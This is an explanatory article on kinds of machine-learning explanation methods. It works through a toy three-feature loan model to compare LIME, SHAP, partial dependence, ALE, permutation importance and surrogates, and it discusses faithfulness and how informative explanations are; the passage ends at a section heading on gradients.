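# Types of AI explanation: global and local, model-specific and model-agnostic, feature and data attribution, cooperative and adversarial

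## Models, explanations and the four distinctions

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that develops ways to explain why a model produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. Banks, hospitals and courts use models whose calculations outsiders cannot see, and some of those calculations are too complex even for specialists to follow. Researchers have responded with many explanation methods, which differ in three ways. They may explain a single decision or the model as a whole. They may need access to the model's internal parts or only to its outputs. They may point to information about the case at hand or to the past data from which developers built the model. A fourth distinction, which does not depend on the method, is whether the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it want the same thing.

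### A model with three features

A model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction, a score or a decision. Each item of information in the description is a feature. Developers usually create the function by giving a learning algorithm a set of past cases with known outcomes, called training examples. The algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs fit those outcomes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, formally separate learning from prediction. A learner takes *n* cases with *m* features each, along with their known outcomes, and returns a predictor *b*. The predictor takes a new case *x* and returns *b(x)*. Editing *x* changes one prediction, while editing the training examples and running the learner again may change *b* and therefore every prediction.

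Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three yes/no features. H is 1 for an applicant with an income of at least €40,000, L is 1 for an applicant with low debt, and A is 1 for an applicant who lives in area A. Where the answer is no, the feature is 0. The bank has fitted this formula to its past loans:

Score = 20 + 30H + 10L + 20HL + 10A

It approves everyone who scores 40 or more. Three yes/no features allow only eight different inputs, shown here with the features in the order H, L, A:

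| Input (HLA) | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Decision | reject | reject | reject | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |

The term 20HL adds points only for an applicant who has both a high income and low debt. A high income therefore adds 30 points for someone with high debt and 50 for someone with low debt.

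One applicant has low debt, an income below €40,000 and an address outside area A, so the input is 010. The formula, which only the bank knows, gives a score of 20 + 10 = 30, and the bank rejects the application.

The eight scores completely describe what this model does, and anyone who had them all could work out the formula by subtraction. This is not possible with real credit models. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that such systems represent people by dozens or hundreds of features. Thirty yes/no features already make more than a billion combinations, so an explanation has to select what to include.

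### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

A model that people cannot inspect is usually called a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The bank's formula is a black box only because the bank keeps it secret. It is simple enough for a loan officer to work out on paper, so publishing it would let anyone understand it. Publishing a deep neural network would help much less, because nobody can follow its millions of multiplications one by one.

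Some kinds of model are simple enough to read. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, if-then rules and linear models as the ones that researchers commonly recognise. A decision tree is a sequence of tests on features ("is income at least €40,000?") that ends in a decision, so each path through it reads as a rule. A model's size matters as well as its kind. Molnar (2025), in the *Methods Overview* chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, would call a model entirely interpretable only if it is something like a very short tree or a linear regression with very few terms. A reader can still interpret single coefficients in a regression with hundreds of features, or the path that one case took through a huge tree, but not the whole model.

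If a model wasn't built to be readable, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which is computed afterwards. This is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Guidotti and colleagues measure the imitation by its fidelity, meaning how well its outputs match those of the black box. The rule "approve anyone with an income of at least €40,000" matches the bank's model on seven of the eight inputs and fails only on 011, an applicant the bank approves with exactly 40 points. The rule gives the right decision for the rejected applicant, but it is a misleading explanation of that rejection because it suggests that only a higher income could have helped, when an address in area A would have supplied the ten missing points.

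Rudin's case against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions rests on gaps of this sort. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Every explanation of a black box is therefore wrong somewhere, and a person who relies on one that is right 90% of the time cannot tell when it is wrong. An explanation can also produce the same outputs as the model while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of rearrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model with race among its features to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. This reply is sound, but it does not address ProPublica's other finding, reported by Guidotti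 and colleagues, that COMPAS rated Black people who did not reoffend as high-risk twice as often as white people who did not. That finding compares outputs with outcomes, so it does not depend on which features the model uses.

Rudin argues that developers should build readable models from the start, and denies that this generally reduces accuracy. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. The argument is strongest for data of this kind, where each feature already means something, as in a credit file. Rudin grants that deep learning has greatly improved performance on images, though image models can also be made partly readable. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) still see a trade-off between interpretability and performance in *Transparent AI*, but advise developers to choose readable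 models whenever performance allows.

A label such as "inherently interpretable" is also a claim that developers must verify, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is attention, the weights that some language models compute for the words of a text. Several researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output.

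### Faithful is not the same as convincing

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce the kind of reasons humans give, but those reasons may have nothing to do with the model's decision.

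The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that the same person living in area A would have got the loan, since input 011 scores 40. This explanation sounds arbitrary, perhaps even like an admission of discrimination. A letter saying that the income was too low and that the address played no part would sound reasonable, but the claim about the address would be false.

The recipient cannot tell the difference by reading the letter. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with explanations than without does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better by learning to trust the sensible-looking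 highlights, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it possibly the worst case when a judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score for the model's real reasoning.

Research by Han and colleagues (2023), which Ramachandram and colleagues cite, suggests that expertise offers little protection. Laypeople based their trust on how faithful an explanation was, while domain experts based theirs on how well it matched what they already believed. Presumably the laypeople could judge faithfulness only because someone had given them evidence of it, which a rejected applicant does not normally get.

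Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which the explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg think that continuing to produce such counterexamples is unproductive, and that researchers should instead establish for which models, tasks and regions of the input an explanation is faithful enough to use.

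### Four questions about one rejection

A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all cases. The applicant wants to know about one rejection, so they need a local explanation, such as that their score would have been 80 instead of 30 with an income of at least €40,000. A global explanation of this bank's model would be that everyone with a high income gets a loan, and anyone else needs both low debt and an address in area A.

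A model-specific method uses the internals of one kind of model, such as the weights of a linear model or the cut-offs of a decision tree (*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, 2021). A model-agnostic method needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs. The bank can use either kind. The applicant does not have the formula, so they can use only a model-agnostic method, and only if the bank is willing to score made-up applications.

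*Does the explanation point to the features of the input or to the training data?* Features would be more useful to this applicant, who may be able to raise their income but cannot change other people's past loans. A feature attribution divides a decision among the features by giving each one a score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats attribution as a narrow task within explanation, which also includes counterfactual explanations. These describe a change to the input that would have changed the decision. A data attribution scores each training example for its influence on the decision, which would interest an applicant who suspected that the bank had learned from faulty records. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds component attribution, which scores the model's internal parts,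 such as the neurons of a network. If the terms of the bank's formula count as its parts, 20HL contributed nothing to this applicant's score, because H is 0.

Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative when everyone involved gains from an accurate explanation, as when developers look for errors in their own model. They call it adversarial when the party explaining and the party asking want different things. The bank and the applicant are in an adversarial setting once the applicant contests the rejection, because the applicant wants grounds for overturning it and the bank wants it to stand. The bank is the provider of the explanation, the applicant is its recipient, and an auditor may examine the matter as a third party. This sense of "adversarial" is unrelated to adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool a model.

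Unlike scope, access and the choice between features and training data, the parties' interests depend on the situation rather than the method, so the same method can be used in both cooperative and adversarial situations. A data scientist at the bank might search for counterfactuals to check whether the model behaves oddly, and find that a rejection can be reversed by changing the applicant's income or by changing the address alone. The data scientist would be glad to have caught the result about the address. The department that answers complaints could run the same search and get the same two results, but it would have good reason to send the applicant only the one about income.

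### Where the distinctions come from

Surveys established the vocabulary for scope and access. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues distinguished explaining a model, which requires a comprehensible imitation of the whole black box, from explaining an outcome, which requires only the reasons for one case. They also noted that the works they reviewed mostly left their scope implicit. By 2021, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues could present three pairs as the existing taxonomy in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*: readable or post-hoc, global or local, and model-agnostic or model-specific. There were so many schemes by then that Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) surveyed the surveys to merge them in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) still use the three pairs to sort methods for analysing tissue images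 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, and add that a method's position on one axis does not determine its position on the others.

Data attribution began in statistics. In the 1970s, statisticians were measuring how much a regression changes when they leave out one observation, a history that Molnar traces in *Influential Instances* (2025). *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a related technique from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Zhang and colleagues find that feature, data and component attribution developed in separate communities, which have often given different names to similar ideas. All three use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with features, training examples or neurons as the players. General surveys of explanation have mostly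 focused on predictions, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) found only a few that deal with data.

The distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings is the most recent. Bordt and colleagues proposed it in 2022, observing that machine-learning researchers tended to assume cooperation without saying so, while the legal debate was mostly about disputes.

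### Eight methods and where they fall

The table classifies eight well-known methods by their scope, the access to the model they need, and what they identify as influential. Two of them rely on gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes as one of its inputs or internal values changes slightly. Influence functions use gradients of the model's error with respect to its fitted parameters.

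| Method | What it returns | Scope | Access | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | a simple model that imitates the black box near one case | one decision | outputs | features |
| SHAP | Shapley values for the features | one decision; combined values describe the whole model | outputs | features |
| Counterfactual explanation | a changed input that gets a different decision | one decision | outputs | features |
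| Permutation feature importance | the rise in error after shuffling one feature's values | whole model | outputs | features |
| Integrated gradients | scores from gradients added up between a baseline input and the actual one | one decision | internals | features |
| Grad-CAM | a heatmap of the image regions behind an output | one decision | internals | features |
| Influence functions | the estimated effect of giving a training example slightly more weight | either | internals | training examples |
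| Deletion and retraining | the measured effect of leaving a training example out | either | outputs, training data and learning algorithm | training examples |

No method in the table traces a decision to training examples using only the model's outputs. These methods require either retraining the model without those examples or computing gradients inside it, and an outsider who can only submit inputs can do neither. Deletion and retraining is hard to classify as model-specific or model-agnostic because it works for any kind of model but requires far more than the model's outputs.

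The table also lacks a method that uses a model's internals to rank features for the whole model. Gini importance, which Molnar mentions, does this for random forests, models that combine many decision trees. Such methods are the exception in some fields, such as computational pathology, where Innani and colleagues find that most methods are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

Surveys sometimes classify the same method differently. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a network's output back through its layers to the input. Bodria and colleagues mark it as model-agnostic, while Innani and colleagues put it in a family they describe as typically model-specific. "Model-specific" fits the definitions better, because the method cannot run without access to the network's layers.

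Sometimes the same explanation can be classed as both model-specific and model-agnostic. One can explain a linear regression's prediction by multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data. The results, Molnar points out, are Shapley values, which most people class as model-agnostic, although this calculation takes them directly from the model's coefficients. This shortcut does not work for the bank's formula, because the 20 points of the HL term belong to income and debt jointly, and no coefficient determines how to divide them.

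## Explaining one decision or the whole model

The rejected applicant would have got the loan with an address in area A, but a summary of the bank's model over all applicants would rank address last among the three features. Both statements are true, because the first is about one decision and the second is about an average. Most global methods produce averages. LIME, the best-known local method, also averages, but mainly over cases close to the one being explained.

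### Average effects

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw one for income, an analyst takes the bank's past applications, sets income to the same value *v* in all of them, has the model score the edited applications and averages the scores:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ b(xᵢ with income set to v)

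Repeating this for other values of *v* gives a curve. If the bank's eight possible inputs are equally common, the average score is 30 with every income set to low and 70 with every income set to high. Income therefore moves the score by 40 points on average. The same calculation gives 20 points for debt and 10 for area.

Applicants care about decisions more than scores, so we can count how often changing a feature changes the decision. The eight inputs form four pairs that differ only in income, and switching income reverses the decision in three of them. The bank approves both applicants in the fourth pair, 011 and 111. Switching area reverses the decision in only one pair, 010 and 011, and 010 is the rejected applicant. If a bank employee told this applicant that area hardly matters, that would be correct about the model as a whole but misleading about the rejection.

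Partial dependence has a second weakness when features are related. Suppose housing in area A is too expensive for anyone with a low income, so inputs 001 and 011 never occur, and the other six are equally common. Setting every income to low still makes the model score 001 and 011, although the bank has no data on such people. Apley (2016) warns in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that a simple formula of the right form may extrapolate well to such inputs, but a flexible model such as a regression tree can't be expected to.

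One could instead average only over people who exist. In the six-input town, residents of area A score 75 on average and everyone else 45. That makes area look worth 30 points, when the formula gives it 10. The other 20 come from income and debt, mostly income, since everyone in area A earns well. Apley compares this to the bias in a regression that omits a relevant variable.

Apley's method, accumulated local effects (ALE), avoids both problems by averaging small differences. To measure the effect of income, the analyst divides its range into narrow intervals, such as €30,000 to €32,000. The model scores each real application in an interval twice, with income set first to the lower edge and then to the upper edge and everything else unchanged. The analyst averages the differences within each interval, adds up these averages from the lowest income upwards, and shifts the resulting curve so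 that its mean is zero. Every edited application stays close to a real one, and the effects of debt and address cancel out of the difference unless they change the effect of income. ALE needs two scores per applicant, while partial dependence needs one per applicant for every point on the curve.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that ALE reduces extrapolation but does not remove it. ALE is also of little use for a yes/no feature, such as being in area A, because the feature cannot change by a small amount.

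### Permutation importance

Partial dependence and ALE describe how the output changes with a feature. Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on that feature. The analyst records the model's error on a dataset, shuffles one feature's values among the cases, and records the error again. The increase in error is the feature's importance.

Suppose the bank's past decisions were all correct and the eight inputs are equally common. Shuffling a yes/no feature then changes its value for half the applicants. For income, three quarters of those changes reverse the decision, so the error rises from zero to 37.5%. For debt and area, which tie, it rises to 12.5%. If the analyst instead treats the scores as correct and measures squared error, the error rises by 850 for income, 250 for debt and 50 for area, making debt five times as important as area.

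Shuffling also creates combinations of inputs that no real person has. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In the six-input town, the decision for every real applicant depends on income alone, but shuffling area moves some applicants with low income and low debt into area A, where the model approves them. These approvals count as errors and occur in about 5.6% of cases, so area gets a positive importance although it changes no real decision.

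Hooker and Mentch measured the size of the problem in simulations where they set the true effects. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and five of the features had a weight of 1. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models fitted to the same data got the order right. This misranking therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, which is a common combination. Shuffling a correlated feature creates many cases in parts of the feature space that have no data. A random forest fills those parts with averages from neighbouring regions, so its prediction can jump even if the shuffled feature is irrelevant.

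Hooker and Mentch recommend either removing the feature and retraining the model, or shuffling the feature in a way that preserves its relationship to the others. Borgonovo and colleagues develop the second option. They first convert the values to a bell-curve scale, so that the results stay within the observed range. Then they predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. If the dependence between the features takes a form called a Gaussian copula, the shuffled cases follow the same distribution as the real ones.

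Restricting the shuffling changes what the importance score measures as well as the score's quality. Restricted shuffling measures only what a feature adds to the others, so two features that duplicate each other both score close to zero. Unrestricted shuffling can give both a high score. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that a feature's permutation importance need not approach zero even as its correlation with another feature approaches 1. High scores for both features may be acceptable to an analyst who wants to know what the model uses, but would not be to one who wants to know which data the bank could stop collecting.

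Neither version measures how important a feature is outside the model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) finds that models that predict almost equally well can rely on the same feature to different degrees. In the six-input town, the bank's formula and the rule "approve high incomes" make the same decision about every real applicant, but only the formula uses area.

### A readable surrogate

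A global surrogate is a readable model that imitates the black box over all cases. The analyst has the black box score a set of inputs, fits a small tree or linear formula to those scores instead of to the true outcomes, and measures how well the two agree. Fitting a linear formula to the bank's eight scores gives

Surrogate score = 15 + 40H + 20L + 10A

The coefficients are the partial dependence effects. This surrogate accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores and gives the right decision on all eight inputs, but its score is off by five points each time because it cannot represent the extra points for combining a high income with low debt. It estimates that a high income adds 40 points to this applicant's score, when it actually adds 50.

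An analyst who wanted something simpler would probably drop area, the least important feature. The best formula without it is 20 + 40H + 20L, which is right on seven of the eight inputs. The exception is 010, the applicant who asked for an explanation, who gets 40 points and an approval.

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* claims that anyone who can interpret a model globally can also explain a single prediction. That is true for someone who has the bank's complete formula, but not for someone who has only a summary, however accurate it is on average.

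### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a surrogate to the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with four steps. It makes altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and has the black box score them. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually linear with only a few features, that minimises

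Σ weight(z) × (b(z) − g(z))²

where *z* is an altered copy, *b* the black box and *g* the simple model. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

The bank can score all eight inputs, so LIME doesn't need to sample to explain the rejected applicant's result. Suppose each feature changed from the applicant's input, 010, divides the weight by four. Then 010 has weight 1, inputs with one change have weight 1/4, and the opposite input, 101, has weight 1/64. LIME can explain either the score or the decision, with approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0. The table compares LIME's coefficients with those of a fit that weights all inputs equally.

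| What the simple model imitates | Weights | High income | Low debt | Area A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | equal | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Score | falling with distance | 46 | 14 | 10 |
| Decision | equal | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Decision | falling with distance | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

With equal weights, LIME becomes the global surrogate. With local weights and the decision as its target, the coefficient for area rises from 0.25 to 0.64, close behind income. If the weights fall off still faster, the coefficients approach 1 for income, 0 for debt and 1 for area, which shows that changing either income or area alone would have got this applicant the loan. An explanation of the score can't show this about area, because the formula adds the same ten points for everybody, but those points change the decision only for applicants close enough to the approval threshold.

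The table also shows LIME's main weakness. The person who runs LIME chooses how quickly the weights fall. The explanation returns to the global average if the neighbourhood is too wide, and may describe a quirk that holds for hardly anybody else if it is too narrow. When there are too many inputs to score, LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty. Drawing more copies helps but takes longer. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

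If the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear model will fit it well there. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it with the explanation, and a recipient should ask for that figure.

### From many local explanations to a global one

Local explanations can expose faults in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the held-out test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that the test posts shared. To help people find such faults without reading thousands of explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues built a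 version of LIME that picks a small, varied set of cases to inspect.

The more common method is to average explanations of individual predictions. SHAP gives every feature a Shapley value for each prediction, and analysts take the mean of the absolute values over many cases as the feature's global importance. They use absolute values because positive and negative effects would otherwise cancel. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which effects cancel completely. It contains the term 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Raising X₁ by one unit moves the output up by 3 in half the cases and down by 3 in the other half, so the partial dependence of the output on X₁ is flat.

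Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation but discards the direction. A SHAP ranking shows that X₁ is important but not whether increasing it raises or lowers the prediction. *φ-Table* (2025) therefore uses the ranking only to select features, then fits a small readable model to the black box's output, which gives each selected feature a signed coefficient. For X₁ that coefficient would be close to zero, because its effect has no single direction.

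Averages also hide interactions that change the size of an effect but not its sign. A high income adds 30 or 50 points depending on debt, so the average of 40 is wrong for every applicant. Individual conditional expectation plots show this by drawing the curves that partial dependence averages, one for each applicant. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures the spread of individual effects as their typical distance from the average effect. In the bank's model, this distance is 10 points for income, 10 for debt and 0 for area. The zero is accurate for the score but would reassure an analyst too much, because the effect of area on the decision varies widely.

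Another measure, Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, is the share of the variation in two features' joint partial dependence that comes from their interaction. For income and debt it is about 5%, which sounds negligible even though the interaction term raises the value of a high income by two thirds.

A single interaction value can also fail to show how features interact. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares a rule that requires either of two conditions with one that requires both. On suitably chosen inputs, the two rules get the same Shapley interaction value. The paper proposes recording, for each prediction, whether a feature is sufficient alone, the other features are sufficient without it, either is sufficient, or only the combination is. If a feature counts as absent when it is 0, applicant 111 would have got the loan through income alone or through the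 other two features together. Applicant 011 needed both low debt and the address.

A feature's average effect also depends on the size of the group it affects. Area changes the decision only for people with a low income and low debt, who make up a quarter of the eight equally common inputs. If they were 2% of the bank's real applicants, area would change 2% of decisions, and any average over applicants would be near zero, even though area would matter just as much to the people in that group.

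Herbinger and colleagues propose "regional" explanations, whose scope is between local and global. Their algorithm splits the cases into groups within which the features interact as little as possible. In their example, splitting by X₂ gives one region where X₁ raises the output and another where it lowers it. Splitting the bank's applicants by debt gives two income effects, 30 and 50, each exact for everyone in its group. A regional explanation is longer than a global one, and a model with many interactions may need more regions than people are willing to read.

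### When a low score justifies dropping a feature

Analysts often use averaged SHAP values to decide which features to drop from a model. *MinShap* (2026) notes that such rankings generally lack formal statistical guarantees. Shapley values measure a feature's average contribution, but the decision to drop it depends on whether it adds anything to the other features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who showed that the axioms behind Shapley values do not make them suitable for choosing a subset of features.

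In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found that a model can depend on a feature whose average SHAP value is exactly zero. In their counterexample, the data for two features form a ring. The model's output on the ring depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. SHAP simulates a missing feature by filling in values from other cases, which produces points off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs at those points so that the contributions cancelled.

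They propose shuffling every column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The average then covers artificial combinations of feature values as well as real ones, so it can no longer be small while the model relies heavily on the feature. For a model with *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that if the average is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar guarantee, with an added error term, holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation.

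The bound is useful for models with few features. With three features and an average of 0.001, the error is below 0.009. With thirty features, the same average gives a bound of 0.9, which is uninformative because a constant output of 0.5 never has a squared error above 0.25. The average would have to be below about 0.0003 for the bound to be informative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features, and present their result as a way to fix a widespread practice.

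Their advice to shuffle is compatible with Hooker and Mentch's advice to stop, because the two guard against opposite errors. Shuffling can make an irrelevant feature look important, as it did with area in the six-input town, while averaging over only real cases can make a feature that the model uses look irrelevant. A low score after shuffling is therefore good evidence for dropping a feature, but a high score is weak evidence for keeping it. Even a low score reflects only the average error, which can be small while one group bears all of it. For example, the bank's surrogate without area was accurate for most people, but not all.

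### How much one explanation reveals about the model

Global averages can mislead about a single case. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied the opposite inference, from the explanation of one case to the model. They start with the set of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of tests. The model's output for the case rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it makes the remaining set less complex.

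They measure complexity by how well the models in a set can fit pure noise. Draw *n* random cases, give each a label σ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model in the set F whose outputs match the labels best. The average quality of that match over many draws is the Rademacher complexity:

R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

If the remaining models can still fit any labels as well as before, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model treats other cases. The definition gives the expected answer for linear models, since a linear model's output and gradient at one point determine it everywhere. Only one candidate remains, so the complexity falls to zero.

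The usual explanations fail for flexible models. The table gives the main results for four kinds of explanation, including anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "low income means rejection", with a stated precision, which is the share of cases covered by the rule that get the same decision.

| Explanation of one case | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
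| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with a limited slope that changes at a limited rate |
| Counterfactual | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |

The proofs all rely on the fact that a flexible enough model can satisfy the explanation and still do anything elsewhere. Changing a differentiable function in a tiny area around the explained case can give it the required gradient without altering its outputs at the random test cases. A counterfactual fixes the decision at one more point, and a deep tree can fit that point along with all the others. SHAP is harder to satisfy because its values depend on the model's behaviour across much of the input space. But a deep tree can fit the test cases with regions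 so small that they miss every input used to compute the SHAP values, and still keep the overall average that SHAP requires. For an anchor with exceptions, the tree can fit the test cases inside the rule with regions small enough to preserve the stated precision.

For gradients to be reliable, the model's slope must be limited and must also change slowly. Otherwise, a small ripple in the model could produce any gradient. The same problem affects models that are almost linear overall but have tiny, steep ripples, because a gradient depends only on the model's behavior at a very small scale.

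The other way to make an explanation informative is to ensure that it holds for a whole region of inputs. An anchor without exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the decision for every case it covers. "Low income outside area A means rejection" is such an anchor for the rejected applicant. A counterfactual is informative if it comes with a guarantee that no closer input gets a different decision, but practical search methods do not provide this guarantee. For functions with a limited slope, a gradient is informative if the provider also guarantees that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance. Someone must be able to vouch for each of these guarantees, and an auditor may have too few cases in a small region to check them.

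These results hold even when the provider is honest and the explanations are computed perfectly. Adding more explanations does not necessarily help, since Günther and colleagues note that any number of uninformative ones remain uninformative together. But if the bank truthfully tells the applicant that the same application with a higher income would succeed, the applicant has learned something definite and useful, though not how the bank treats other people. Günther and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can deduce anything tangible from current explanations unless the developer vouches for simplicity or stability is therefore too strong.

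The theorems about counterfactuals, SHAP and anchors also assume continuous data, in which every individual input has probability zero. Among the bank's eight equally common inputs, one counterfactual settles an eighth of all cases, so it is informative by the same definition. With thirty yes/no features it would settle less than a billionth of cases, which still satisfies the definition but is almost useless. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can establish whether an explanation carries information but not yet how much, and that they do not study what people do with it. They also do not show that modern models are complex in the sense that makes explanations uninformative. They cite image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, the kind of smoothness that helps gradient explanations. Their paper's title states a conjecture, and they have proved a first version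 of it for particular methods and sets of models.

### Choosing the scope

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. The first calls for a local explanation and the second for evidence about many cases. A loan officer deciding whether to override a rejection needs a local explanation, and so does the applicant. A bank choosing between two models, or a regulator checking whether addresses influence lending, needs a global explanation, preferably one that shows how effects vary between individuals and reports results for small groups separately. A regional explanation is better where a feature helps some people and harms others.

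A lender has probably used a global explanation in place of a local one if every rejected applicant receives the same reasons in the same order. Another sign is a summary that gives the wrong decision for the case it is supposed to explain, as the surrogate without area does for 010. The opposite mistake is to present one applicant's explanation as the lender's policy. That explanation may not hold for other applicants if near-identical applicants receive conflicting explanations, or if a LIME ranking changes when the analyst widens the neighbourhood.

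The bank can check the reasons in a rejection letter by changing each feature the letter lists and scoring the application again. For this applicant, changing the income or the address reverses the decision, while raising the debt only lowers the score to 20. A letter based on the global ranking of scores would have listed income first, debt second and area last.

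## Methods that need the model's internals and methods that need only its outputs

A bank can quickly change one feature of an application and score it again, but the applicant cannot. The explanation methods people can use and the explanations they can check depend on how much of the model they can access.

### Levels of access

The weakest useful form of access is a file of past decisions. An auditor who has one can look for patterns but cannot choose the inputs. In the six-input town, for example, the bank's formula and the rule "approve high incomes" would produce the same file. An auditor who can submit inputs can tell the two apart with one made-up application, 011. The table shows what stronger forms of access add.

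| Access | What it makes possible | What it reveals about the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions for chosen inputs | a search for counterfactuals; LIME fitted to decisions | eight queries show who gets a loan, but not that 011 passes with no points to spare |
| Scores for chosen inputs | SHAP, partial dependence | five queries give the whole formula to someone who knows that only income and debt interact |
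| Gradients | saliency maps, integrated gradients | how steeply the score rises with each feature at the applicant's input |
| Weights and structure | tree-specific Shapley values, component attribution | the formula, term by term |
| Training data and code | deletion and retraining | how the formula would change without certain past loans |

A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. A bank that sent its loan records to a software company to train a model may have the training data but not the model's weights. Companies that publish a language model's weights often do not publish its training data.

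The developer normally has all five levels of access. A bank that bought its model usually gets decisions and scores through the vendor's software, and the vendor may treat the rest as a trade secret. An auditor has whatever the bank, a contract or a law provides, which can range from a file of decisions to a full copy of the model. The applicant has only their own application and the decision on it.

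Outsiders are in a similar position with many language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) observes that these models' size and often proprietary nature make gradient-based methods nearly impossible to apply. A well-funded auditor could pay for the computing power that a large model requires, but still could not use these methods without access to the weights.

### Gradients in neural networks

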